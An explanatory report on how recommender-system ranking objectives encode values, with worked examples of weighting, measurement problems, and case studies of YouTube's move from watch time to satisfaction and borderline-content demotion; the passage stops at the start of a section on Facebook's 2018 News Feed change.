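# Values in recommender system objectives and who answers for them

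## How a recommender's objective encodes values

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for a person who usually hasn't searched for anything specific. Social media feeds, video apps, music services, online shops and news sites all use them, and a large platform may run several at once, with separate ones for the main feed, account suggestions, notifications and advertisements. Each ranks items by a numerical score. A recommender's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise, and the choice of objective determines which consequences of showing an item count and how much weight each gets.

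A recommender's objective reflects a choice about values, meaning what a person or group considers important in life. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) is a synthesis by academics, civil society researchers and staff of companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. It argues that designers cannot escape this choice merely by avoiding harm. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true news to show. Someone who objects to ranking by clicks still has to say what to rank by instead.

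### From a pool of items to a ranked feed

Most large recommenders work in roughly the same way. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, crude search then cuts the remaining pool, which can hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit this person at this moment. Next comes ranking, which does most of the personalising. For each candidate, machine-learning models predict several outcomes, such as the chance of a click, a like or a comment, or the number of minutes the person will watch. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight (the number that says how much one predicted outcome counts against the others), adds up the results and sorts the candidates by their totals:

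score = w₁ × prediction₁ + w₂ × prediction₂ + …

A last pass rearranges the top of the list, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen, and applies any remaining filters and demotions. A demotion lowers an item's rank without removing it from the platform.

To see what a weight does, suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a viewer will watch each video and the chance that the viewer will be satisfied afterwards. The predictions are 10 minutes and 0.3 for video A, and 6 minutes and 0.8 for video B. The app scores each video as minutes + w × satisfaction, where w is the weight on satisfaction.

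| Weight w | Score of A (10 + 0.3w) | Score of B (6 + 0.8w) | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | A |
| 4 | 11.2 | 9.2 | A |
| 8 | 12.4 | 12.4 | tie |
| 12 | 13.6 | 15.6 | B |

At w = 8, B's extra 0.5 chance of satisfaction exactly offsets its four fewer minutes of viewing. The app ranks A first if w is below 8 and B first if it is above 8. Whoever sets w decides how many minutes of viewing one satisfied viewer is worth, and better predictions would not determine the right number.

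A weak satisfaction model would change the weight's effect. If it gave A 0.5 and B 0.6, the two would tie at w = 40 instead of w = 8. An outsider can't tell how much a weight matters without knowing the spread of the predictions it multiplies. Companies usually disclose neither, although X has published some of its weights.

Real formulas are longer than this one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of this kind, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments for context. Some platforms use a neural network to produce the score. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explains that the company then first writes rules that give each past behaviour, such as a like or a follow,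 a value, and trains the network to predict that value for new items. The company still chooses the weights, but it applies them in the training data instead of the formula.

Most of the predictions concern engagement signals, which are records of behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that designers think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. On that definition, every engagement signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something valued. A formula can also include quality scores that are the same for every viewer, and predictions of how a person would answer a satisfaction survey asking whether an item was worth their time.

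### How a company turns a concern into a ranking change

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) looked at cases in which designers had changed large recommenders to serve some value, and found the same three steps each time. Designers identify a concept, such as clickbait. They operationalise it by finding a way to recognise instances of it, usually a metric or a set of labelled examples from which a model can learn. Then they adjust the system to show people more or less of it.

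Clickbait shows how much work the middle step involves. Early recommenders ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded headlines that promised more than the article delivered. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back, and Facebook also compared clicks with shares. Hand-made measures like these could not capture even such a simple concept very well, and companies went on to train classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. For other concepts, the data may come from surveys or professional judgement. Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

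The adjustment can happen at three stages. During training, engineers add the concept as another target for the model to learn. At launch, managers track how common the concept is and favor product changes that improve that figure. When serving recommendations, the system removes, promotes or demotes individual items according to their classification.

The launch decision is easy to overlook because it isn't part of a formula. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can be said to maximise something: the terms in the ranking function, the metrics that decide whether a feature launches, a team's goals over six to twelve months, and company-wide figures such as daily users or revenue. These levels can conflict. For example, a company could give satisfaction a large weight in its ranking function and still approve only changes that raise daily use.

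In 2021 Stray and colleagues criticised the pattern they had found. Companies handle problems one at a time, often once those problems are widespread, and fixing one may cause another that is harder to measure. For example, optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each round of research, labelling and training takes months or years. Attention goes to the problems that system designers notice, which favours issues that affect them and their friends, as well as their own moral views.

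Users seldom take part in setting a recommender's objective. The paper describes an exception, a volunteer food delivery service where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and a vote among the models then decided how to allocate deliveries. Settings and buttons give users of the large platforms some say, but most companies at the workshop behind the 2024 paper said that only a few per cent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts.

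The 2022 synthesis follows an imaginary news company that wants more political diversity in its recommendations. The team studies possible side effects, defines a metric, compares designs, builds one and tests it. If engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain in diversity justifies the loss. If the change survives, the team may set a limit, called a guardrail, on how far later changes can reduce diversity, and keep checking whether the metric still tracks the diversity they wanted. The product team typically chooses the metric alone, though outsiders could take part, and Stray and colleagues cite a few experiments in which they did.

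### How companies measure the effect

The standard way to test a ranking change is an A/B test, an experiment in which randomly chosen users get the changed ranking and others keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the change caused it. A company's launch test typically lasts one or two weeks, which can be too short to get even the direction of the effect right.

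Cunningham and colleagues collected two examples of early engagement results that later reversed. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the formula, including the ones against clickbait. After a month, those users were more active than the rest by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. In both cases, a team that trusted the early figures would have dropped the quality terms.

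The usual remedy is a holdout group, a set of users whom the company exempts from changes for months or years and compares with everyone else. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run such groups for at least twelve months, but they warn that a company could cheat by no longer retraining the models that serve the holdout group. Those users' feeds would get worse, making the new system look good by comparison. Holdouts also share a limitation with most A/B tests, because they compare groups of viewers. When a ranking change leads creators to make different videos, those videos reach both groups, so the comparison misses the effect however long the test runs.

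Surveys can capture what behaviour can't show, but they yield few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, reports that a questionnaire appeared on about 0.5% of video views and that users clicked on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which works out at under one response per 10,000 views. Companies therefore train a model on the few answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. One platform told the 2024 workshop that such predictions typically correlate with real answers at only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

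The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Several workshop participants had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion, which is a stronger reason not to take survey-based ranking at face value. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" as a survey question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

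Companies also track prevalence, the share of what people see that falls into some category, such as harassment or nudity. Prevalence is a direct check on whether a demotion worked, provided the classifier identifies the category correctly. Classifiers are often wrong about harassment, because whether a message feels like harassment depends on who sent it and what came before. A classifier trained on labels from outsiders has little of that context. Broad outcomes are even harder to measure. Ranking changes seldom move general well-being or political polarisation by more than 0.05 standard deviations within one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. A null result therefore doesn't show that platforms have no effect on society, as stated in the 2024 paper.

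All these measures become less reliable once a company begins to optimise for them. This effect is usually called Goodhart's law. A measure changes its meaning when people know that consequential decisions depend on it, as when teachers teach to the test. This can happen in a recommender in at least two ways. Creators adapt, for example by asking followers for likes because they believe that likes raise a video's ranking. Even if creators did nothing, a system that picks the ten highest predictions out of a thousand would tend to pick items whose value the proxy overstates. Proxies can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. If older people read more slowly, dwell time will overstate how satisfied they are.

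### What companies have reported about retention and quality

The 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and the Integrity Institute, an organisation that works on platform design. Pinterest and LinkedIn employees helped write it. The paper records what practitioners believed at the time. Some of its claims rest on published studies and leaked Facebook documents, and others only on what participants said about their employers' private experiments.

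They agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than a chronological feed does, but thought that using engagement alone was not the best way to retain them. Many had found that items with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health, and most believed that giving quality a positive weight raises retention in the long run. Actions that take time, effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, seemed to matter more for retention than quick ones. There was no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention. Experiments would have to be numerous, large and long, while estimates from ordinary usage data mix up the effect of the feed with differences between users.

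Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, uses its choice of ranking objective as a selling point. In *A better internet is possible*, on its site for businesses, the company says it tunes its ranking towards deliberate actions, above all saves, instead of views alone, and that step-by-step guides and self-care ideas then rise to the top in place of gross-out videos and conspiracy theories. The trade publication MediaPost, in *Pinterest Shares Ranking Secrets As It Shifts Signals*, quotes a warning from the company's guide to the subject that optimising purely for engagement can surface low-quality or even harmful content. These are a company's descriptions of its own product, addressed partly to advertisers.

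By 2024, five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual items, and several had seen their predictions correlate with retention, but the paper identified no clear public evidence on survey-based ranking. Some has appeared since.

The most detailed study comes from Meta. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) surveyed three separate samples of 59,000 to 76,000 users in 18 countries, questioning each user right after a recommended video. They asked one sample whether the video was worth their time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They then tested which answers helped predict whether a user came back the next day. A model without survey answers was right 78% of the time, and adding the answers about returning raised that to 83%. The answers about time well spent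 and interests made no significant difference.

The team then trained a model to predict each user's answer for each video and built it into the final score. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, a demotion that grows as the chance falls below 0.38, and no change in between. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percentage points, give or take 0.026, a gain in retention barely distinguishable from zero. The drop in complaints was much clearer, with reported content down 1.36 points and "not interested" clicks down 2.6. With the winning question, the company asks users to predict its own target, and a person may well expect to return to something they would rather use less.

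Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos, built on the question about interests. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that retention improved, but gives no figure. This is in slight tension with Bakhshi and colleagues' finding that answers to the same question did not help to predict who returns. Both could be true, since a signal that adds nothing to a forecast may still improve a feed, but this is hard to judge without knowing the size of the retention effect.

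At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues fed answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" into the ranking model and tested it for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, watch time by about half a per cent in each, and the retention measure by 0.04%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, with around 12 million users in each group, of a ranking that favours content people later come back to. Clicks on revisited content rose by roughly 1%. A correlational study, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), fits the workshop's view of deliberate actions. It examined what barely active users did just before they started using the platform much more, as about 4% of them did. Several shallow signals seemed to be linked to this increase, but the link reversed once the researchers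 allowed for how many items each person had seen. Saves and deep engagement were still linked to the increase after that adjustment.

Public evidence now shows that surveys can improve a feed by the companies' own measures without necessarily reducing usage. The effects on retention are tiny where they have been quantified. The survey-ranking tests with a stated length lasted one and two weeks, which may be too short, since early figures at YouTube and Facebook were still misleading after three weeks and a month. Retention is also only a proxy for long-term value to users, which Moehring and colleagues define by users' considered, forward-looking preferences. People return to an app out of habit as well as because they were glad they used it.

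### Accountability

Every step described so far can take place inside one company. Its staff pick the concept, write the survey question, set the weight, run the test and decide whether the result is good enough. Accountability is the duty to explain a choice to someone else who can check the explanation and impose consequences. A company blog post about a new ranking signal explains a choice, but readers cannot check its figures, and if they disbelieve them they can do little except stop using the service.

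Checking requires an audit, in which someone other than the team that runs a recommender examines it, with or without the company's cooperation. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues extend the idea to the recommender's metrics. They argue that the people a measurement affects need a reason to accept it as legitimate, even if it is accurate, and that an independent audit is one way to give them a reason. Moehring and colleagues would require platforms to publish the input data and weights of their recommenders, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the results of their year-long holdouts. An independent auditor would examine the holdouts, and would need to see both the frozen system and the current one to catch any neglect of the frozen system that makes the current one look better. Moehring and colleagues also want companies to disclose the metrics by which they judge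 their product teams. Companies reward teams for short-term gains in usage, and a published weight on satisfaction may mean little if the people who maintain it earn their bonuses for something else.

Four questions therefore apply whenever a company changes its recommender's objective in the name of some value, or a public body tells it to. What changed? What reason did the company or the public body give? How did anyone measure the effect? And who outside the company could check the answers or impose consequences?

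## YouTube's move from watch time to viewer satisfaction

YouTube publicly changed its recommender's goal three times between 2012 and 2019. In 2012 it switched from ranking for views to ranking for watch time, the time people spend watching. By its own account, it turned to what it calls satisfaction in 2016. In 2019 it began to demote certain videos regardless of how much viewers watched or liked them. Each change addressed a fault in the previous measure, and most of the evidence that each one worked comes from YouTube itself.

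### From views to watch time

When YouTube began building a recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same list. YouTube recalled in a 2021 post that few people watched those videos and that most viewing came from searches and shared links. The company later matched each viewer with people of similar habits, but it still ranked videos to increase views. A view counted even if the person left after a few seconds, which rewarded clickbait. In the post's example, someone looking for Wimbledon highlights keeps landing on videos of fans talking about the match in their bedrooms, and each of those clicks counts as a view.

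YouTube changed how it chose suggested videos in March 2012, and announced that October that it had changed its search ranking too. In a post to creators, YouTube explained that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched next, so shortening a video to get more people to finish it would not help. YouTube said it made the change because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and because longer viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they found and brought more chances to earn revenue. The post also compared YouTube with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day.

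Accounts of the immediate effect conflict. YouTube told creators in 2012 that total viewing time rose at once, and in 2021 it added that views had dropped by 20%. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported at the time that both views and total time had fallen, while the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. With 20% fewer views, the average view would have to last 25% longer to keep total time constant, but Softpedia's figures show a rise of only about 17%. However, the two sets of figures may cover different months or parts of the site, and Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views. The later trend is clearer, as YouTube told Business Insider, in *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the change.

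Watch time also became a company-wide goal. Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that in the autumn of 2012 the chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about a fifth of the time people spent watching television. People were then watching roughly 130 million hours of YouTube a day, based on the monthly total in its post to creators. Susan Wojcicki, who took over in 2014, believed that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people", according to MediaPost's *How YouTube's Big Goal Backfired*. YouTube reached the target in 2016, as its vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, announced in February 2017 in *You know what's cool?*. He still presented time spent as the better way to understand whether a viewer really enjoyed a video.

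### Satisfaction and quality watch time

In a 2021 post, YouTube acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe. A spokeswoman quoted in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) said the company had changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

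YouTube's own explanation of that change leaves out the years when it focused on watch time. In January 2019, YouTube wrote that it had responded to clickbait by focusing on satisfaction "instead of views". But it had already replaced views with watch time in 2012, for the same reason. Critics inside and outside the company, cited by Bergen and Shaw, say the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos during those years.

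The 2016 date also means the turn to satisfaction overlapped with the last year of the billion-hour goal. As Cunningham and colleagues pointed out, a company can put one measure in its ranking function and judge its teams by another. YouTube's engineers could add predictions of satisfaction to the ranking while the company was still pursuing its watch-time goal, and YouTube didn't explain in its posts from those years which took priority when the two conflicted.

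Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics over the previous two years. One was the total time people spend on the site, including time spent writing and reading comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that do something more constructive than keep people glued to their phones. Their anonymous sources said both metrics affected recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators. YouTube uses corporate metrics like these to decide how it pays its staff, so the definition of quality mattered, but the company had not settled on one. It declined to comment on either metric.

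YouTube could not get that definition from viewers' ratings alone. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who seek out an extreme channel tend to like it. Ratings can also be misleadingly low, as when viewers angry about YouTube's policies for creators piled dislikes onto the company's own review of 2018.

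### How a survey answer becomes a ranking signal

YouTube's 2021 post outlines how it uses surveys, and two papers by Google researchers give more detail. The papers don't name the platform they studied, but its surveys closely resemble YouTube's. Both use a five-point scale and count only 4 and 5 as satisfied, though some details may differ.

YouTube picks an item from a person's recent history and asks how satisfying it was. It shows these surveys uniformly to all users, as Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*. Users answer about 2% of the surveys. YouTube also asks why they gave a high or low rating, for instance whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.

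YouTube then counts "valued watch time", the time viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars. Twenty minutes on a video they rate three stars add nothing. Because the measure still counts minutes, a long video that someone liked counts for more than a short one they liked just as much.

In the 2020 paper, a neural network predicts the missing answers from facts about the user (such as recent activity and favourite topics), the item (such as its age and popularity) and the context (such as the device and time of day). YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data and checks its model's predictions against them.

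The answers are also a skewed sample. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that satisfied people respond more often, so a model that learned only from responses could misjudge people who seldom respond. They trained the network to predict the chance of a response as well, and weighted each answer by the inverse of that chance. An answer from a group in which 1% respond then counts twice as much as one from a group in which 2% do, although they capped the weights to stop a few answers from dominating. Errors fell for the groups least likely to respond, and in a live test the new predictions reduced dissatisfying experiences overall, with the greatest improvement in those groups. The correction depends on how accurately the model predicts response rates. Li and colleagues observe that, across the field, most methods for filling in missing answers still depend on behavioural proxies or strong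 causal assumptions.

The last step is to combine the predicted answer with the engagement predictions. The system in the 2020 paper does this when it ranks the final list. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes doing it at an earlier stage, in one of the programs that propose candidates for ranking. This program learns by reinforcement, meaning that it adjusts its choices to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward had consisted of engagement alone. The researchers multiplied it by the predicted probability that the user would be satisfied, and set the reward to zero if that probability was 0.75 or less.

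The cut-off matters more than the multiplication. Suppose engagement is measured in minutes, and a 20-minute video has a 0.7 chance of satisfying the viewer while a 10-minute one has a 0.9 chance. Plain multiplication ranks the longer video higher, by 14 to 9. With the cut-off, the longer video scores zero because its chance of satisfying the viewer is too low. If that chance rose to 0.8, it would rank higher again, by 16 to 9, so longer videos still have an advantage above the cut-off. In the live experiments, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cut-off did both.

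Over a month-long A/B test, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures depend partly on predictions from another satisfaction model, so they are weaker evidence than they look. But the actual survey answers also improved, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer one- or two-star ratings. Dislikes fell by 1.11%, although the researchers had not trained the satisfaction model on them.

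The 2025 paper has good evidence that surveys add information that watching behaviour doesn't already show. In more than two million interactions with a survey answer, people who finished a larger share of an item tended to rate it higher, but those who had watched the same share often gave very different ratings. The ranking formula, however, uses a prediction of what people would say in a survey. The model that makes this prediction relies heavily on past behaviour, and adding the time a person spent on the item made it considerably more accurate, so the prediction depends partly on how long people watched.

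### The ranking system Google described in 2019

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), written by Google engineers, is the most detailed public description of YouTube's ranking. It describes the system that orders the suggestions beside a video. The system receives a few hundred candidates and predicts several outcomes for each. The engineers sort these outcomes into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Their "satisfaction" is broader than the survey because it includes buttons that many people never press.

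Predicting all these outcomes with one network creates a difficulty. The outcomes share most of their inputs, but what helps to predict a click may get in the way of predicting a like. The engineers' solution, called a multi-gate mixture of experts, uses several small networks, the experts, which all see the same input. Each outcome has its own gate, which decides how much to draw on each expert:

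mix for outcome k = gate₁ × expert₁ + gate₂ × expert₂ + …

The gate values add up to one and vary with the input. In practice, the satisfaction outcomes depended heavily on a few experts, while some engagement outcomes shared several experts with one another.

The system also has to avoid learning from its own past choices. People click on whatever is at the top, so a video can collect clicks just because the old ranking put it there. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learns, during training, how much of a click to attribute to position. The live system then ignores position. This correction raised engagement by 0.24%.

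Finally, the system combines the predictions into one score by "weighted multiplication", using weights the engineers tuned by hand. They don't print the formula, but the usual form raises each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If the weight on satisfaction is 1, halving the predicted satisfaction halves the score, and if the weight is 2, the score drops to a quarter. With a sum, as in the earlier example of minutes and satisfaction, a very long video can more easily make up for a poor rating. The engineers chose the weights "to achieve best performance on both user engagements and user satisfactions", but that phrase doesn't specify how much of one they would give up for the other.

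A/B tests on YouTube compared the mixture of experts with an ordinary shared network, measuring each model's size by the number of multiplications it needs.

| Model | Size | Time spent on recommended videos | Survey ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared network | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
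| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

More than half of the best model's gain in survey ratings could have come from size alone, since the larger shared network achieved a 1.89% gain without any experts. The paper gives neither the length of the tests nor margins of error. The tests compared ways of making predictions, so they reveal little about the balance between watch time and satisfaction. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has cited the paper while arguing that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper shows that engagement remained in the formula, but it doesn't give the weights needed to tell whether engagement counted for more than satisfaction.

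This type of model stayed in use for some time. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) is about a YouTube ranking model that predicts several outcomes at once.

### Demoting borderline content

A system that optimised perfectly for satisfaction would recommend flat-earth videos to people who enjoy them. YouTube wrote in its 2021 post that a viewer may report being very satisfied with such a video, but "that doesn't mean we want to recommend this type of low-quality content". For news, science and similar subjects, the company puts its own judgement of quality above both watch time and survey answers.

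YouTube announced the main step in January 2019. It would recommend less of what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its videos. These videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube described this as a balance between free speech and its responsibility to users. In 2021 it added that misinformation changes quickly and that there is often no clear consensus about it, which made removal harder to justify, and that many advertisers avoid such videos.

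To classify a video, evaluators from outside the company first watch it and judge its quality, with up to nine opinions per video, according to YouTube's December 2019 post *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. Medical doctors assess videos about specific treatments. The evaluators are trained using Google's public guidelines for rating search results, as YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* explains, and they work separately from the reviewers who remove videos for breaking the rules. To decide whether a video is borderline, they consider whether it is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. To decide how authoritative it is, they consider the speaker's reputation, the expertise the subject needs and whether the video delivers what it promises.

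YouTube combines these judgements into scores and trains models to reproduce them. The models then classify every video on the site, and the recommender demotes any video they classify as borderline. For news and information, the recommender also gives more promotion to videos with higher authoritativeness scores.

Evaluators and experts judge which individual videos in the training data are borderline. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that YouTube relies on them and doesn't itself decide what is borderline. But YouTube chose the guidelines and the questions, and it decides how to combine nine opinions and how far to demote a borderline video. Outsiders can read the evaluators' instructions because the guidelines are public, but they can't do the same for most ranking signals. YouTube's posts don't give the cut-off or the classifier's error rate.

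### What the 70% fall covers

By December 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes to reduce these recommendations, and it reported that the watch time they produced had fallen by an average of 70%. According to a footnote, the figure compares the 28 days up to 14 October 2019 with the time in January when YouTube first took action. It covers only the United States, and only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

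The 70% fall in watch time covers only recommendations to non-subscribers, leaving out subscribers' recommendations, searches and links from other sites. YouTube wrote in 2021 that borderline videos got most of their views from other sources like these, so total viewing could have fallen much less. The figure also compares two periods rather than randomly chosen groups. If the makers of such videos uploaded less, or people had less reason to look for them because of what was in the news, watch time would have fallen without any change in ranking. YouTube also uses its own classifier to identify borderline videos, so a video the classifier misses isn't demoted and is probably missing from the statistics too.

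YouTube was less consistent about an earlier figure, a fall of more than 50% that it reported in June 2019. *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, on YouTube's main blog, applies the figure to watch time from recommendations, but the version of the same post on Google's Indian blog (2019) applies it to the number of views. The two need not fall by the same amount, since a few long videos can account for much of the watch time.

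By March 2021, YouTube had extended its demotion of borderline videos to every market where it operates, according to a YouTube leaflet on recommendations. Its stated goal was to keep views of these videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. On a service with a billion hours of viewing a day, 0.5% would be about five million hours a day, although this conversion is rough because the goal counts views, not hours.

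### What outside audits can measure

An outsider would need YouTube's classifications and its records of what people watched to check the 70% figure. Auditors have had less data than that, and have usually collected recommendations and made their own judgments about the videos.

One method is to follow recommendation links from video to video, as *MythTriage* (2025) did to look for myths about opioid addiction. It ran 73 search queries on YouTube, sorted the results of each in four ways and kept the top ten from each sort. It then collected the first four recommendations from every video, the first four from each of those, and so on through five levels. This gave 342,707 recommendation links and 164,085 different videos. Such a crawl can establish how common a kind of video is among the recommendations around a subject. It can't measure how often real people see the myths, because the search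 results involved no user data and the crawl followed every branch, including those that hardly any viewer would choose. A single crawl in 2025 also can't test a 2019 change, which would require recommendations collected before and after it.

Another method uses automated accounts that imitate viewers. A researcher can test personalisation by giving two accounts viewing histories that differ in only one respect. However, the accounts follow a script, and one that always accepts the next recommendation may reach videos that few people reach. Data from volunteers avoids this problem because it records what YouTube recommended to real people. But volunteers choose to take part, and their recommendations reflect their own past viewing as well as YouTube's ranking.

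This is one reason why the dispute over extreme content has been hard to settle. YouTube wrote in 2021 that recent independent papers had found no steering towards extreme videos, and that people's consumption of political content mostly reflected preferences visible across their online habits. Mozilla cites a 2022 audit by Haroon and colleagues as one source for its claim that the recommender has an ideological bias. Evidence about what people watch doesn't refute a claim about what the system offers them. Consumption of extreme videos can be low even if the recommender offers them too often to the few people who have already shown an interest.

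### Mozilla's test of the user controls

If YouTube's measures of satisfaction are wrong for a particular viewer, that viewer can dislike a video, mark it as "not interested", ask for no more recommendations from a channel, or delete videos from their watch history. In 2022 Mozilla examined whether these controls work. Through its RegretsReporter platform, 22,722 volunteers contributed a record of the 567,880,195 videos that YouTube had recommended to them. Mozilla called the study the largest experimental audit of YouTube by independent researchers. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 of the participants about how much control they felt they had.

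The controls did not have a major effect on recommendations. Mozilla concluded that "Don't recommend channel" sent a stronger signal than "dislike", but that neither reliably stopped unwanted videos. Even after giving negative feedback, some participants kept getting videos that might fall under YouTube's policies on firearms, graphic content or hate speech. Many described a process of trial and error, and some resorted to logging out, opening new accounts or using privacy tools.

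The volunteers agreed to help Mozilla study a recommender that it publicly criticises, so they may have been unhappier with YouTube than most users. This affects the survey more than the comparison between buttons, because if "don't recommend channel" works better than "dislike" for unhappy users, there is little reason to expect the reverse for everyone else.

The button's weak effect is less surprising given how the ranking is designed. In the system that Zhao and colleagues described, a dismissal is one of several outcomes that the model learns to predict. A viewer who presses the button probably expects a filter, but the press only adds a piece of training data, whose influence depends on the weight engineers have given to dismissals. Mozilla asked YouTube to explain on the button itself what it would do. It also suggested treating user feedback as the most important signal, above watch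 time, because participants had watched some videos as guilty pleasures or clicked on them by accident and did not want more of the same.

Mozilla also proposed tools that would let researchers simulate viewers and run experiments. YouTube had said in December 2019 that it was exploring ways to let external researchers study its systems, and in 2022 it announced an interface for academics. According to Mozilla, the academic interface seemed to offer the same data as the public one, only in larger quantities. It did not include what people watched or what YouTube recommended to them, and it was open only to researchers at accredited institutions, which excluded journalists and Mozilla. Mozilla expected more from the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, because it gives vetted researchers a right to data on the risks recommenders pose.

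### What YouTube discloses now

According to YouTube's help page as of February 2026, the recommender aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Its signals include watch history, likes, "not interested" clicks and survey responses. YouTube advises creators to ask whether their audience likes a video instead of whether the algorithm does. The company chooses which of the audience's reactions to count and overrules some of them, so this advice, though reasonable, makes the ranking seem to reflect the audience more directly than it does.

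YouTube's main public page on recommendations no longer explains valued watch time. In January 2022, the page still described how YouTube used star ratings to turn minutes watched into valued minutes. The June 2026 version, *Recommendations*, mentions satisfaction surveys and external evaluators but doesn't explain how either affects the ranking.

Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in an interview summarised in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) that the company wants to know how people feel about the time they spend as well as what they do. He said YouTube now uses large language models to understand what is in a video. Previously, the system mostly memorised which viewers a video tended to suit.

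YouTube doesn't publish its weights. In a 2021 post, it argued that transparency "isn't as simple as listing a formula", since the system learns from more than 80 billion signals a day and the importance of each depends on the viewer. A share, for example, reveals little about what someone likes if they share everything. This is a fair point about the predictions, which no outsider could follow one by one. It applies much less to the last step, where Zhao and colleagues hand-tuned the weights for a limited set of predictions. YouTube could have published those few weights without explaining the signals behind the predictions.

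## Facebook's changes to social interaction and political content

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the personalised list of posts on which people spend most of their time on the site. While YouTube had been looking for a better measure of whether viewers enjoyed what they watched, Facebook said it wanted people to watch less and talk to each other more, and it scored posts by the interactions they prompted. Outsiders know this change in unusual detail because a former employee disclosed internal documents about it. Facebook later showed less political content from 2021 and more from 2025.

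### The reasons for the 2018 change

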